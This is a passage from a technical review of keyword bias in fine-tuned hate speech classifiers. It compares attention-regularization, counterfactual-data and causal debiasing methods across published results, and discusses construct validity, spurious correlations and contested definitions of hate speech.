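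Deleting the names reduced false positives on the articles about as much as the stronger penalty did, so that reduction alone doesn't show whether the penalized model used context. However, the penalized model, which still had the names in its input, detected 69% of the hateful posts, compared with 60% for the model without them. The penalized model therefore seems to have used the names together with other words.

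The Stormfront results are less clear. Deleting the names hardly changed the share of articles flagged, which suggests that most of those errors had another cause.

After training with the penalty on Gab, "muslim" fell 1,855 places in the ranking of the most influential words, and "jews" fell 773. Kennedy and colleagues point out that words such as "poisoned" and "blamed" rose. "Infection" and "rotting", which are common in dehumanizing comparisons, also rose. But "stayed" rose 5,606 places and "alive" rose 1,013, and neither has an obvious connection to hate. The model may have replaced some of its old shortcuts with words that were not on the list of penalized terms.

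### Wider attention without a word list

The penalty depends on having the right list of words. *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues, 2022) tested the penalty on English tweets about women, first with the full list and then without "woman" and "women". Bias was measured with template sentences such as "I hate all ___" and "I love all ___". Removing the two words lowered the average subgroup AUC from 0.781 to 0.686, below the 0.710 of ordinary BERT. Even with the full list, the penalty lowered F1 for misogynous tweets from 0.702 to 0.605, so the good result on Gab did not carry over. The penalty also introduced errors, such as flagging a tweet that called a girl hysterical and celebrated with her, which ordinary BERT had correctly passed.

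Attanasio and colleagues, whose paper is the source of the example "As a Muslim woman, I agree", proposed a penalty that needs no list. They argue that a word can come to dominate the output when the model builds its representation from too narrow a context. To measure the width of that context, they average a token's attention weights over all heads in a layer and apply a softmax to the averages. They then calculate the entropy of the result:

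Hᵢ = −Σⱼ aᵢⱼ ln aᵢⱼ

Here aᵢⱼ is the share that token i draws from token j. The entropy is highest when token i draws equally on all tokens and lowest when it draws on only one. The training loss rewards high entropy:

L = L′ − α Σ H(layer)

H(layer) is the average entropy of all tokens in a layer, and the sum covers BERT's twelve layers. For a text of four tokens, equal weights give an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39. If the average weights are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, their entropy is 0.17, but the extra softmax evens them out and raises it to 1.28. The entropy after the softmax therefore differs much less between narrow and wide attention than the entropy of the weights themselves, although a larger α can compensate.

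The next table compares this method with ordinary BERT and the listed-name penalty. The third dataset contains English tweets about many groups. The researchers used Google Translate to translate the list of names into Italian.

| Dataset and measure | Ordinary BERT | Listed-name penalty | Entropy method |
|---|---|---|---|
| English misogyny, subgroup AUC | 0.710 | 0.781 | 0.801 |
| English misogyny, F1 on tweets | 0.702 | 0.605 | 0.708 |
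| Italian misogyny, subgroup AUC | 0.473 | 0.455 | 0.486 |
| Italian misogyny, F1 on tweets | 0.836 | 0.817 | 0.847 |
| Many groups, subgroup AUC | 0.694 | 0.562 | 0.743 |
| Many groups, F1 on tweets | 0.701 | 0.862 | 0.919 |

The English misogyny result is the most informative because it implies that the model became better at distinguishing "I hate all women" from "I love all women". Uniformly reducing the weight of "woman" could not have raised the subgroup AUC by 0.09.

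In Italian, every model scored below 0.5 on the templates, which is worse than guessing, so the gain of about 0.01 doesn't show better understanding. Yet the same models had F1 scores above 0.8 on real Italian tweets, so a classifier can do well on its own dataset even if it can't separate simple hateful sentences from harmless ones. The F1 scores for the third dataset are even less informative because 88% of its tweets count as hateful. Flagging all of them would give an F1 of about 0.94, higher than any method in the table.

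These results do not establish that narrow attention caused the errors. The penalty covers every token, including "you" and "the", and training with it also changes the rest of the network. The comparison did not include a general method for reducing overfitting, such as stronger weight decay, which might have had a similar effect.

Some evidence links narrow attention to skewed training data. After ordinary fine-tuning, the words with the lowest entropy in the English misogyny data included "girls", "shut" and "stupid", and those in the Italian data included "bella" (beautiful) and "zitta" (shut up). Several of the lowest-entropy words occurred almost exclusively in hateful posts, although on average such words appeared in fewer than 5% of posts. The lowest-entropy words also included "trying", so low entropy does not reliably identify hostile words or group names.

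### Teaching the model where to look

Researchers can train attention to follow the words that people consider important, instead of spreading it widely. This requires human rationales, which Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected for hate speech in *HateXplain*. They searched Twitter and Gab with a lexicon and had three crowd workers label each of 20,148 posts as hateful, offensive or normal. If the majority chose hateful or offensive, two or three workers highlighted the words that justified the label. They highlighted about 5.5 words per post on average, and posts in the dataset have about 23 tokens.

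A model that followed these rationales perfectly would still often attend to keywords such as slurs. The three most common content words in the rationales for hateful posts were two slurs and "moslems", which appeared in 30% of those posts.

Mathew and colleagues averaged the workers' highlights into a target for the attention of BERT's classification token. For normal posts, which had no highlights, the target was equal attention to every word. They then added the mismatch between the target and the model's attention to the training loss. Eilertsen and colleagues later proposed Supervised Rational Attention (SRA), which trains a single attention head in layer 8 with this loss:

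L = L′ + α × (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − rᵢ)²

Here n is the number of tokens, aᵢ is the head's attention to token i, and rᵢ is 1 if at least half of the annotators who gave a rationale marked that token and 0 otherwise. The second term applies only to hateful and offensive posts.

The attention weights add up to 1, so the head can't give each marked word a weight of 1. The loss is lowest when the head divides its attention equally among the marked words. In a post with 20 tokens, five of them marked, the average squared difference is 0.160 if each marked word gets a weight of 0.2, 0.228 if all 20 tokens get equal weight, and 0.300 if all the attention goes to one unmarked word.

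To measure bias, both studies calculate the subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUCs for each community and combine them with a generalized mean that gives the worst results the most influence:

M = [ (1/N) Σ mₛ⁻⁵ ]^(−1/5)

N is the number of communities and mₛ is the AUC for community s. If one community has an AUC of 0.9 and another 0.6, M is 0.67, compared with an ordinary average of 0.75. The last two rows of the table measure faithfulness. Comprehensiveness is how much confidence falls when the words with the most attention are removed, and should be high. Sufficiency is how much it falls when only those words remain, and should be low.

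| Measure | Ordinary BERT | HateXplain's attention training | SRA (α = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.690 | 0.698 | 0.696 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.674 | 0.687 | 0.682 |
| Subgroup AUC | 0.762 | 0.807 | 0.714 |
| BPSN AUC | 0.709 | 0.745 | 0.718 |
| BNSP AUC | 0.757 | 0.763 | 0.835 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.447 | 0.424 | 0.417 |
| Sufficiency | 0.057 | 0.160 | −0.013 |

HateXplain's training raised the subgroup AUC, a measure of fairness, on real posts, but apparently not by making the model attend to the same words as people. Token F1 between the model's attention and the words people highlighted fell from 0.497 to 0.411.

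SRA made the model less likely to rank an attack on a group below a harmless post about something else (the BNSP AUC), but it barely changed how well the model separated hateful from harmless posts about the same group (the subgroup AUC). When Eilertsen and colleagues varied α from 0 to 100, the subgroup AUC stayed between 0.711 and 0.722, even though SRA shifted the head's attention a lot. The table shows a higher subgroup AUC for ordinary BERT, but that figure comes from a different study.

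The two methods' results may differ because HateXplain trained the model to spread its attention across the words in harmless posts, whereas SRA gave it no guidance on those posts. A method without such guidance may do little to prevent false positives. The methods also differ in the loss and the layer they train, so this explanation needs a direct test.

Two posts that Eilertsen and colleagues show suggest that too much attention to keywords doesn't cause every error. In the first, the writer compares admitting refugees to letting "rabid foxes into your chicken coop". The annotators labeled it hateful and marked words such as "refugees", "rabid" and "foxes". Ordinary BERT gave "hateful" a probability of 7% and "offensive" 90%, but its attention was scattered over neutral words, so attention to keywords did not cause this error. SRA moved the attention to the marked words and raised the probability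 of "hateful" to 39%, but the final label was still wrong because "offensive" had 60%.

The other post uses a reclaimed [slur] for a friend. The SRA head gave 99% of its attention to the two fragments of the slur, and the model correctly labeled the post as not offensive. Two chosen examples can't show what is typical, but they show that a model can be right when it attends almost entirely to a slur and wrong when it hardly attends to keywords.

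### Annotators who mark different words

Both methods treat the marked words as the correct reasons for a label, although people often disagree about them. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.42 for labels and 0.49 for rationales in HateXplain. Agreement is higher (0.75 and 0.62) in the expert-annotated Portuguese dataset that Eilertsen and colleagues used.

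One post calls people who support illegal immigration and Muslim refugees idiots. Two annotators labeled it hateful and marked "immigration" and "islamic" but not "idiot". The third labeled it offensive and also marked "idiot". They may have disagreed about whether the target was liberals or Muslim refugees. Most definitions of hate speech cover contempt for Muslim refugees but not insults to liberals. A majority vote removes "idiot" from the rationale, and with it the evidence for reading the post as an insult to liberals.

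More training for annotators can reduce such disagreement. *X-MuTeST* (2026), which presents a dataset in Hindi, Telugu and English, reports that detailed guidelines were not enough. Agreement rose after annotators attended extra guidance sessions and marked the posts again. However, the new rationales reflect the instructions more than the annotators' first judgments, so a model that matches them has not necessarily learned how ordinary readers recognize hate.

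Muscato and colleagues tested how much the choice of words matters by retraining SRA with different versions of the rationales.

| Words that attention should follow | Macro-F1, English | Macro-F1, Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Marked by at least half of the annotators | 0.682 | 0.906 |
| Marked by any annotator | 0.662 | 0.897 |
| Random selection | 0.659 | 0.904 |
| Weighted by how many annotators marked them | 0.673 | 0.909 |

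Attention trained on the random selection still overlapped well with the human rationales, so the random words probably came from those that some annotator had marked. Classification performance changed by at most 2.3 points. The researchers used one fixed random seed, and Eilertsen and colleagues found that macro-F1 varied by about a point between seeds. So the label seems to depend little on which of the marked words the head attends to. This weakens both the claim that a model needs the right rationales to classify well and the objection that disagreement over rationales would spoil the training.

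The model in the bottom row was also trained on the share of annotators who chose each label, instead of on the majority label. In a variant of this training with a different loss, English macro-F1 was 0.678, almost the same as with majority labels. A version of macro-F1 that compares the model's probabilities with the annotators' shares rose from 0.634 to 0.697. The model was better at predicting when annotators disagree, which a standard score does not measure.

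Labels can also be wrong. Eilertsen and colleagues identified 335 test posts with doubtful labels by examining the model's predictions. Without these posts, SRA's macro-F1 rose from 0.682 to 0.796. Some of these labels may well be wrong, but removing posts whose labels differ from a model's predictions will almost certainly raise that model's score.

### Changing the training posts

If a model relies on keywords because its training data was skewed, better data should reduce that reliance. One option is to add hateful texts without keywords. Another is to add counterfactuals, which are posts that someone has edited as little as possible to reverse their label. "I hate Muslims" could become "I hate Mondays", "I love Muslims" or "I don't hate Muslims". The two posts in each pair share most of their words, so a model has to learn what the edit changed.

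Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, fine-tuned BERT on original posts alone and on a mixture of original posts and counterfactuals. Counterfactuals made up half of the mixture for hate speech and a quarter for sexism. They tested both versions on tweets from other datasets that contained identity terms, and on HateCheck. For sexism, they used only the HateCheck sentences about women. In each cell, the first figure is for original posts and the second is for the mixture.

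| Task and test | Macro-F1 | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, tweets | 0.60 → 0.65 | 0.36 → 0.43 | 0.44 → 0.24 |
| Sexism, tweets | 0.57 → 0.65 | 0.16 → 0.37 | 0.64 → 0.33 |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 0.67 → 0.88 | 0.24 → 0.08 | 0.35 → 0.13 |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 0.49 → 0.53 | 0.32 → 0.49 | 0.57 → 0.41 |

F1 rose on all four tests, but the false positive rate also rose on three of them. The sexism model wrongly flagged more than twice as many harmless tweets with gendered words as before, which F1 alone would not show. On both sets of tweets, the false negative rate fell by more than the false positive rate rose, so the models became better at separating the two classes overall, but they also flagged more posts. A higher threshold might turn part of the improvement into fewer false positives.

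The effect of training on edited examples depends on the type of edit. Sen and colleagues found that hate speech models trained only with edits to identity words had the highest false positive rates. Replacing "Muslims" with "Mondays" teaches a model that the group's name makes the difference between hateful and harmless. The name is necessary to the attack in that pair, but the model may learn that it is sufficient. An edit such as "I love Muslims" keeps the name and changes the label, which teaches the model that the name alone doesn't make a sentence hateful. A mixture of both types reduced false positives without lowering F1.

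This may explain the exception in the table. About 55% of the hate speech counterfactuals changed emotional words, and the model trained on them correctly classified sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims" as not hateful. False positives and false negatives both fell on HateCheck, and putting less weight on group names could not have achieved that by itself. But HateCheck contains similar pairs of sentences, so it resembles the training data. On real tweets, the same training increased false positives.

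Researchers can also remove posts instead of adding them. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on selected thirds of the Founta dataset, combining the hateful and abusive labels into a single toxic label. One third contained the tweets that were hardest for a model to learn, and another contained the easiest. They also trained a main model on the full dataset together with a simple helper model whose only input was a list of keywords found in each tweet. The two models made joint predictions during training, so the main model gained little by learning what the helper had already learned. The researchers then discarded the helper.

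| Training set | Correlation of swear words with "toxic" | Accuracy | False positives, identity terms | False positives, swear words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tweets | 0.67 | 94.2% | 10.2% | 64.7% |
| Random third | 0.67 | 94.1% | 9.3% | 67.2% |
| Hardest third | 0.58 | 94.5% | 6.3% | 62.0% |
| Easiest third | 0.77 | 94.0% | 5.9% | 60.3% |
| All tweets, with helper | 0.67 | 90.4% | 11.2% | 44.6% |

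When the model was trained on the hardest third of the tweets, where identity terms had a weaker correlation with the label, false positives fell, which supports the theory that skewed data causes the bias. But they fell even further with the easiest third, where the correlation was stronger, which contradicts the theory. A word's correlation with the label is not enough to predict how much a model will rely on it, at least for differences of this size. The model trained on the easiest tweets also had a lower F1 on tweets with identity terms, so it may have flagged fewer of them overall.

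No filter brought the false positive rate on swear words below 60%. The helper did, but accuracy fell by almost four points and false positives on neutral identity terms did not improve. Every model, including those that had learned to rely less on swear words, did poorly on separate toxic sentences that contained almost no swear words. The models trained with a helper did better than the others.

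The false positive rate on harmless tweets containing a slur fell from 85.7% to 71.4% with the helper and hardly changed with the filters. But these rates are consistent with a test set of only 14 such tweets, in which case the drop is two tweets.

Changing labels reduced dialect bias more than filtering did. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-3 to rewrite tweets in African American English as mainstream American English. If a classifier judged the rewritten version harmless, they changed the original's label from toxic to harmless. They relabeled 954 of the 8,260 tweets in the dialect that had been labeled toxic. The false positive rate on the dialect fell from 16.8% to 12.7%, while the best filter reduced it to 13.7%. In a separate collection of tweets by authors who had stated their race, the gap between the shares of Black and white authors' tweets that the model flagged fell from 5.4 to 3.7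 percentage points.

This suggests that some of the bias came from the labels, which filtering by difficulty would not reliably correct. But the researchers agreed with only 84% of the 50 changes they checked, and they warn against using the procedure in practice.

### Separating intent from style

Zhao, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection*, tried to build the distinction between meaning and wording into the model. Their system, CADET, which first appeared in October 2025, divides RoBERTa's vector for a post into four parts that represent the writer's motivation, the target, the style (explicit or implicit) and the surrounding context. Only the motivation part goes to the hate speech classifier. Additional training losses discourage the parts from sharing information and require the classification to stay the same when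 the system switches the style from explicit to implicit.

The main experiment trained models on explicit hate and tested them on implicit hate. CADET's F1 on the four datasets was 0.96, 0.79, 0.67 and 0.84, while ordinary RoBERTa's was 0.82, 0.53, 0.25 and 0.78. This is a large improvement, but ordinary RoBERTa's errors don't fit the keyword explanation very well. On the first and third datasets, its recall was 1.00 and its precision was 0.69 and 0.14, so it apparently flagged nearly everything. A model that depended on slurs should have missed implicit hate instead.

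It is also unclear why the system works. When Zhao and colleagues removed one loss at a time, removing the style-switching loss did the most damage, lowering F1 from 0.99 to 0.75 in the setting they examined. But according to their equations, switching the style leaves the motivation part unchanged. The classifier receives only that part, so its output could not change and the loss would always be zero, though the software may calculate it differently. Precision also stayed at 0.97 or 0.98 in every variant, even when recall dropped to 0.54. This would happen if almost all the test posts were hateful, and flagging every post would then also give an F1 of about 0.99.

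In a more controlled test, GPT-4 rewrote explicit hate in an implicit style, and people kept 375 rewrites that preserved the meaning. CADET had a macro-F1 of 0.76 on these rewrites, compared with 0.68 for the best competing system, so it depended less on explicit wording than the others. None of these experiments included harmless posts with identity terms, so they don't show whether CADET would avoid false positives on sentences like "As a Muslim woman, I agree".

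### Less weight or better understanding

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Take its Essence, Discard its Dross!*, argue that methods which simply suppress keywords also discard useful evidence. In the Founta dataset, 95% of the tweets with one common swear word are toxic, so a model that ignores it will make more mistakes on similar data. They distinguish a keyword's useful effect, which depends on the rest of the post, from its misleading direct effect, which is the same whatever the rest says. Their method estimates the direct effect with a separate branch of the network that sees only the keywords, then subtracts it:

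corrected score = score(post and keywords) − score(keywords alone)

If "Muslims are vermin" scores 3, "As a Muslim woman, I agree" scores 0.8, and the keyword alone scores 1 in both, subtracting the keyword score leaves 2 and −0.2, so a threshold of 0 separates them. Lu and colleagues report better accuracy and fairness than earlier methods on the Founta data. But the subtraction removes only the bias that the separate keyword branch has captured. Another branch processes the whole sentence, including the keywords, and could also learn to rely on them.

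If a remedy removed only the direct effect of a group's name, false positives would fall but the subgroup AUC would stay the same. That AUC rose by about 0.05 with HateXplain's attention training and by 0.09 with the entropy method on English templates, so those models probably did learn to use context somewhat better. SRA left it almost unchanged, and no remedy raised it above chance in Italian. The gains are therefore modest and depend heavily on the dataset.

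Researchers have also improved performance by giving keywords more emphasis. Niaouri, Ghilene and colleagues (2025), in *[MASK]ED*, continued the pre-training of BERT and RoBERTa on posts from 13 datasets of hateful and otherwise unacceptable language. As in ordinary pre-training, the models had to predict hidden words, but errors on words closely associated with a particular label or topic counted for more:

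weighted loss = −w × ln P(hidden word | rest of the post)

If a model gives two hidden words a probability of 0.2 each, each word has an unweighted loss of 1.61. With a weight of 0.9 for a slur and 0.3 for "today", the slur adds 1.45 to the loss and "today" adds only 0.48. After fine-tuning, models pre-trained with such weights had higher average F1 scores than models pre-trained with equal weights for all hidden words.

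The two methods emphasize different things, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with Kennedy and colleagues'. To predict a hidden slur, a model has to learn the contexts in which people use it, and that may later help it distinguish an insult from a quotation. Kennedy and colleagues instead penalized the direct influence of names on the verdict. Niaouri and colleagues did not test for false positives on harmless posts with identity terms, so it is unknown whether the extra emphasis also increased keyword bias.

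Another part of their study shows that a classifier's score can rise when the labels depend more on keywords. They changed a post's label if its highest-scoring word occurred more often under a different label. Under this rule, "He called my son a [slur] and nobody stopped him" could be relabeled as hateful because of the slur. On the combined datasets, F1 rose from 60.2 to 66.9. If the test posts were also relabeled, the score may have risen simply because single words now predicted the labels better. The effect varied across individual datasets, with F1 rising from 77.0 to 87.1 on one but falling from 72.5 to 52.7 on another, where the main swear words were rare.

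## Does the classifier learn the construct of hate speech?

Niaouri and colleagues' relabeling experiment shows that a higher F1 doesn't prove a classifier has become better at detecting hate speech. Social scientists face the same problem when they measure intelligence or poverty, and have developed ways to check whether a measure captures what it is supposed to.

### Measuring something nobody can observe

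Hate speech is a construct, a concept that researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from evidence such as the words of a post. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought this idea from the social sciences to computer science. They distinguish a construct from its operationalization, the procedure that turns it into numbers. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) treats the toxicity of language the same way.

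Jacobs and Wallach give an example from US healthcare, where hospitals used software to find the patients who most needed extra care. The software used each patient's predicted future costs as a measure of need. Even a perfect prediction of costs would have been a poor measure, because Black patients had less access to care and so cost less at the same level of need. They made up only 18% of the patients selected.

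Annotators' labels are a proxy for the definition of hate speech, and a classifier's score is a proxy for those labels. F1 on held-out posts tests only how well the score matches the labels.

Construct validity is the degree to which measurements of a construct are meaningful and useful. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of it, and the table shows how each applies to hate speech.

| Aspect | Question | Example for a hate speech classifier |
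|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | The highest-scoring posts should look hateful to a reader |
| Content validity | Does the procedure capture the whole construct and nothing else? | It should cover polite calls for exclusion and leave out swearing about a late bus |
| Convergent validity | Do the results agree with other, validated measures? | Scores should agree with the judgments of trained experts |
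| Discriminant validity | Do the results track some other construct? | Scores should not follow profanity or dialect |
| Predictive validity | Do the results predict related facts that the procedure did not use? | Members of the group should report high-scoring posts more often |
| Hypothesis validity | Do the results support well-founded hypotheses? | Scores should rise after events known to provoke hate |
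| Consequential validity | What happens when people use the results? | Moderation should not silence the groups it is meant to protect |

Keyword bias is mainly a failure of discriminant validity, because the score depends on whether a post contains a particular word as well as on what the post means. Agreement between classifiers can hide this bias. Two models trained on posts from the same keyword search may agree because they learned the same shortcut, just as two crime-risk scores may agree because both count arrests instead of crimes. Jacobs and Wallach stress that construct validity "is always a matter of degree", so the question is how much of the construct a classifier captures.

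Comparisons between groups require a further property, measurement invariance. A measure is invariant if its results depend on the level of the construct and not on the group:

P(score | construct, group) = P(score | construct)

For hate speech, the relevant group is the one a post is about. If a post about Muslims and a post about women are equally hateful, a classifier should be equally likely to flag them. Otherwise, a researcher who finds more hate against Muslims than against women can't tell whether the difference comes from the posts or from the classifier.

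### The argument from irrelevant changes

The case against fine-tuned classifiers can take the form of a short argument:

1. A classifier that has the construct gives two posts the same verdict if they differ only in words that are irrelevant to whether they are hateful.
2. Fine-tuned Transformers often give such posts different verdicts.
3. Fine-tuned Transformers therefore don't have the construct.

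There is good evidence for the second premise in the case of BERT. Balkır and colleagues' BERT model, trained on the Founta hate labels, flagged as hateful most of HateCheck's neutral and positive sentences about Muslims but hardly any of those about women. HateCheck repeats most of its sentences for each group, so most of this difference must come from the group's name.

The first premise is too strict because it implies that a single inconsistent verdict shows a classifier hasn't learned the construct. People who understand hate speech are sometimes inconsistent too. A change in score from 0.49 to 0.51 also flips the verdict at a threshold of 0.5, though it hardly matters otherwise. If validity is a matter of degree, the premise should be that a classifier falls short of the construct to the extent that irrelevant words change its verdicts often and in a consistent direction.

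Consistency is also not enough to show that a classifier has learned the construct, since one that flags every post is perfectly consistent. A test must check both that the label stays the same after irrelevant edits to a post and that it changes after relevant ones.

It is harder to justify calling slurs and group names "irrelevant". A defender of the classifiers could say that these words are real evidence of hate, so a model that uses them has learned something true.

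### Which correlations are spurious

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, reject this defense for any task that is supposed to test understanding of language. They argue that no single word should carry information about the label, since context can always reverse its effect. In a dataset with two equally common labels, this means:

P(label | word) = 0.5 for every word

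Their example is the word "amazing" in film reviews. It usually signals a positive review, and they accept that using it helps a system built only to classify reviews accurately. But a competent speaker knows that "amazing" can be negated or sarcastic and would not judge a review by that word alone. By this standard, a model that relies on a slur has learned how often people use the slur in hateful posts rather than what makes a post hateful.

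Real datasets almost never meet this standard. Suppose that half of all posts with "Muslim" are hateful, but whoever collects the data skips each harmless one with probability r. The share of hateful posts among those collected is then 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.5, two thirds of the collected posts are hateful, and collecting more posts in the same way doesn't change that. It only makes the deviation easier to detect:

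z = (p − 0.5) / √(0.25/n)

Here p is the observed share of hateful posts among the n posts that contain the word. If p is 0.6, z is 2 when n is 100, which is barely significant, and 20 when n is 10,000.

Models pick up mild statistical links between words and labels as well as extreme ones. Gardner and colleagues gave single words to an ALBERT model (a compact relative of BERT) trained to judge how two sentences relate. Words with the strongest link to a label, including "for" and "to", raised the model's probability of that label by 8 to 15 percentage points compared with words that had the weakest link. Single words are very unusual inputs for such a model, so the effect in whole sentences may differ.

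The standard is a demanding test of understanding, but it treats relying on a slur as the same fault as relying on "border". It is also unclear how far to extend it. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) argues that a model able to exploit single words can also exploit some combinations of words, so these should count as spurious too. But in "Muslims are vermin", the combination of "Muslims" and "vermin" is the attack, and if every predictive combination were spurious, a classifier would have nothing legitimate to learn.

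Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, draws a more useful distinction between words that only correlate with a label and words that are decisive for it. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with positive reviews, since reviewers tend to like pizza. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" doesn't change the sentiment, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does. In Eisenstein's terms, the label is counterfactually invariant to "pizza", so the word is not decisive. He argues that researchers should concentrate on words that correlate with the label without being decisive.

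He illustrates this with an artificial language in which every review is about pizza or sushi:

P(pizza, positive) = (1 + α)/4

P(pizza, negative) = (1 − α)/4

If α is 0.5, these probabilities are 0.375 and 0.125, so 75% of pizza reviews are positive, although the food never determines the sentiment. A model that learns this association will fail wherever people dislike pizza.

A word can also affect the label without correlating with it. Suppose half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones contain a negation. "Delicious" then occurs equally often in both ("was delicious", "wasn't delicious"), and so does "wasn't". Neither word predicts the label on its own, yet changing either one reverses it. Counting words can't show which correlations are spurious, and Eisenstein concludes that identifying them always requires knowledge of the task.

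For hate speech, that knowledge comes from the definition. If the definition protects religion and sex equally, the correct label of "[group] are vermin" depends on whether the group is protected, not on which protected group it is. A classifier may therefore treat "Muslims" as evidence that a post targets a protected group, but not as stronger evidence of hate than "women" in an otherwise identical sentence. This makes the first premise precise for identity terms. There is no equally clear test for slurs, because policies differ on whether a slur alone makes a post hate speech.

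If posts about Muslims are more often hateful than posts about women, it is reasonable for a classifier to give an ambiguous post about Muslims a higher score. This does not justify flagging "I live with two Muslims", because the rest of the sentence makes it clear that the post is not hateful.

### How far words alone can go

If single words are such good evidence, a classifier that ignores context should do fairly well. *Towards Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (Sariyanto, Ulucan and colleagues, 2025) builds one from a list of English words that people had rated for valence (how pleasant the word is), arousal (how active) and dominance (how much control it conveys). The ratings run from −0.5 to 0.5. The method multiplies each rating by a weight, adds up the three results for each word, and averages the sums over the post. One version labels a post as hate speech if the average is negative.

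The weights for words in the hostile range are 0.6 for valence, −1.6 for arousal and 1 for dominance. A word in that range with a valence of −0.4, an arousal of 0.3 and a dominance of −0.2 scores −0.24 − 0.48 − 0.20 = −0.92, wherever it appears in the sentence. The researchers tuned the weights on 1,000 tweets but trained no neural network.

They report that this method can compete with neural networks, including GPT models. Its best F1 on HateCheck was 0.662, compared with 0.270 for a BERT model trained on HateXplain. But more than two thirds of HateCheck's sentences are hateful, so flagging every sentence gives an F1 of 0.815. The last two columns of the table, calculated from the published precision and recall, show information that F1 doesn't.

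| System | F1 on HateCheck | Hateful sentences flagged | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 0.815 | 100% | 100% |
| Word emotions (best version) | 0.662 | 65% | 70% |
| BERT trained on HateXplain | 0.270 | 17% | 13% |
| RoBERTa trained on many datasets | 0.735 | 62% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 0.941 | nearly 100% | 27% |

The word-emotion method flagged harmless sentences slightly more often than hateful ones. It beat the HateXplain model only because it flagged far more sentences of both kinds, and neither separated the two classes well. On two other datasets, DynaHate (posts that annotators wrote to fool a classifier) and MLMA (tweets), the word-emotion method's best F1 scores were 0.650 and 0.819, while flagging every post would have given 0.71 and 0.94. Sariyanto and colleagues say the method may miss implicit hate and flag posts that are merely sad or frustrated.

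The comparison suggests that HateCheck is a good test of whether a model uses context, since a method that ignores context did no better than chance on it. It is not evidence that word emotions are enough to detect hate speech. The RoBERTa model in the table flagged 62% of the hateful sentences and 14% of the harmless ones, which would be hard to achieve by adding up words, so a fine-tuned Transformer can evidently learn more than keywords.

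### Disputed definitions and faulty labels

Another defense is that there is no single construct for a classifier to learn. In *Directions for NLP Practices Applied to Online Hate Speech Detection*, Fortuna, Domínguez and colleagues (2022) argue that defining hate speech is a political act because a definition determines whom to protect and what to sanction. They also warn against treating agreement among annotators as truth. If three annotators all say that cats are better than dogs, their perfect agreement only reveals their tastes. They recommend that researchers specify the groups, places and values a model is meant for.

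Political scientists have the same difficulty defining protests. In *What is a protest anyway?*, Halterman and Keith (2025) found that four codebooks differ on riots, online protests and the minimum number of participants. A report of angry youths smashing shop windows describes a protest under some definitions but not others, and no definition is more accurate than the rest.

Halterman and Keith distinguish operationalization errors, in which an annotator or model misapplies a definition, from conceptualization errors, which come from an incomplete definition. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 posts are hateful in the sense that a researcher intends, and 20 of these attack immigrants. If the written definition omits immigrants, a classifier that applies it perfectly will find only 80 of the 100. In simulations, Halterman and Keith showed that more accurate models can't remove this kind of bias.

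Because definitions of hate speech differ, critics of a classifier need to say which one it has failed to learn. Jacobs and Wallach hold that researchers can measure a contested construct if they state which version they mean. Many of the errors, however, would be errors under any plausible definition. Girón and colleagues compared the definitions of ten organizations and platforms and concluded that all of them require a protected target and hostile content. "I live with two Muslims" has no hostile content, so labeling it hate speech is wrong under all ten. Disagreement over definitions is a stronger defense for errors on "You make me sick", which some datasets would count as abuse, and on reclaimed slurs.

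A related defense, that the model learned correctly from faulty labels, may explain well why a classifier lacks the construct of hate speech, but it is not evidence that the classifier has learned it. If annotators marked harmless posts as hateful because of a keyword, the model learned that pattern from their labels.

Wrong labels in the test data are a more serious problem, because they can make a good classifier look bad. Girón and colleagues discuss several posts they think are mislabeled. One says "[slur] be dirty" and ends with "on my kids". They call its "not hateful" label a clear mistake because the post contains a racial slur and a demeaning stereotype. But the grammar suggests African American English, where the word may be neutral, so the annotators may have been right and the language model that identified a derogatory slur may have been wrong. Asking another model is therefore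 not a safe way to correct labels.

HateCheck is less vulnerable to this objection because its makers discarded sentences with disputed labels. Faulty training labels also can't fully explain poor results on HateCheck, because some models trained on the same labels do very well on it.

### Same labels, different models

Girón and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-type models and much larger language models on the same posts and labels. They compared both with their own method, xList-Hate, which never asks a model whether a post is hate speech. Instead, a language model answers ten yes/no questions about the post. They ask whether it:

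- targets a protected group
- is derogatory or hostile
- contains a slur
- dehumanizes or vilifies the group
- blames the group for social problems
- calls for discrimination or exclusion
- threatens or wishes harm
- incites or endorses violence
- expresses the writer's own view, as opposed to a quotation or satire
- would probably make members of the group feel attacked

The model answers each question separately, so that one answer can't influence another. Each question comes with a short explanation and a few examples. The ten answers form one of 1,024 possible patterns. A decision tree trained on a dataset's labels then uses the pattern to predict whether the post is hateful, in steps that a reader can follow. One tree gives a 60% probability of being hateful to a post that contains a slur, expresses the writer's own view, makes no threat, dehumanizes a group and does not blame it for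 social problems.

The table gives AUCs for some of the models. The last column gives each model's average AUC on the four datasets it was not trained on, including HateCheck.

| Training data | Model | In-domain | HateCheck | Average of four other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | BERT, fine-tuned | 0.869 | 0.663 | 0.742 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Gemma 3 12B, fine-tuned | 0.914 | 0.964 | 0.896 |
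| Measuring Hate Speech | Gemma 3 12B, checklist | 0.842 | 0.904 | 0.871 |
| HateXplain | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.873 | 0.568 | 0.709 |
| HateXplain | Gemma 3 12B, fine-tuned | 0.928 | 0.940 | 0.861 |
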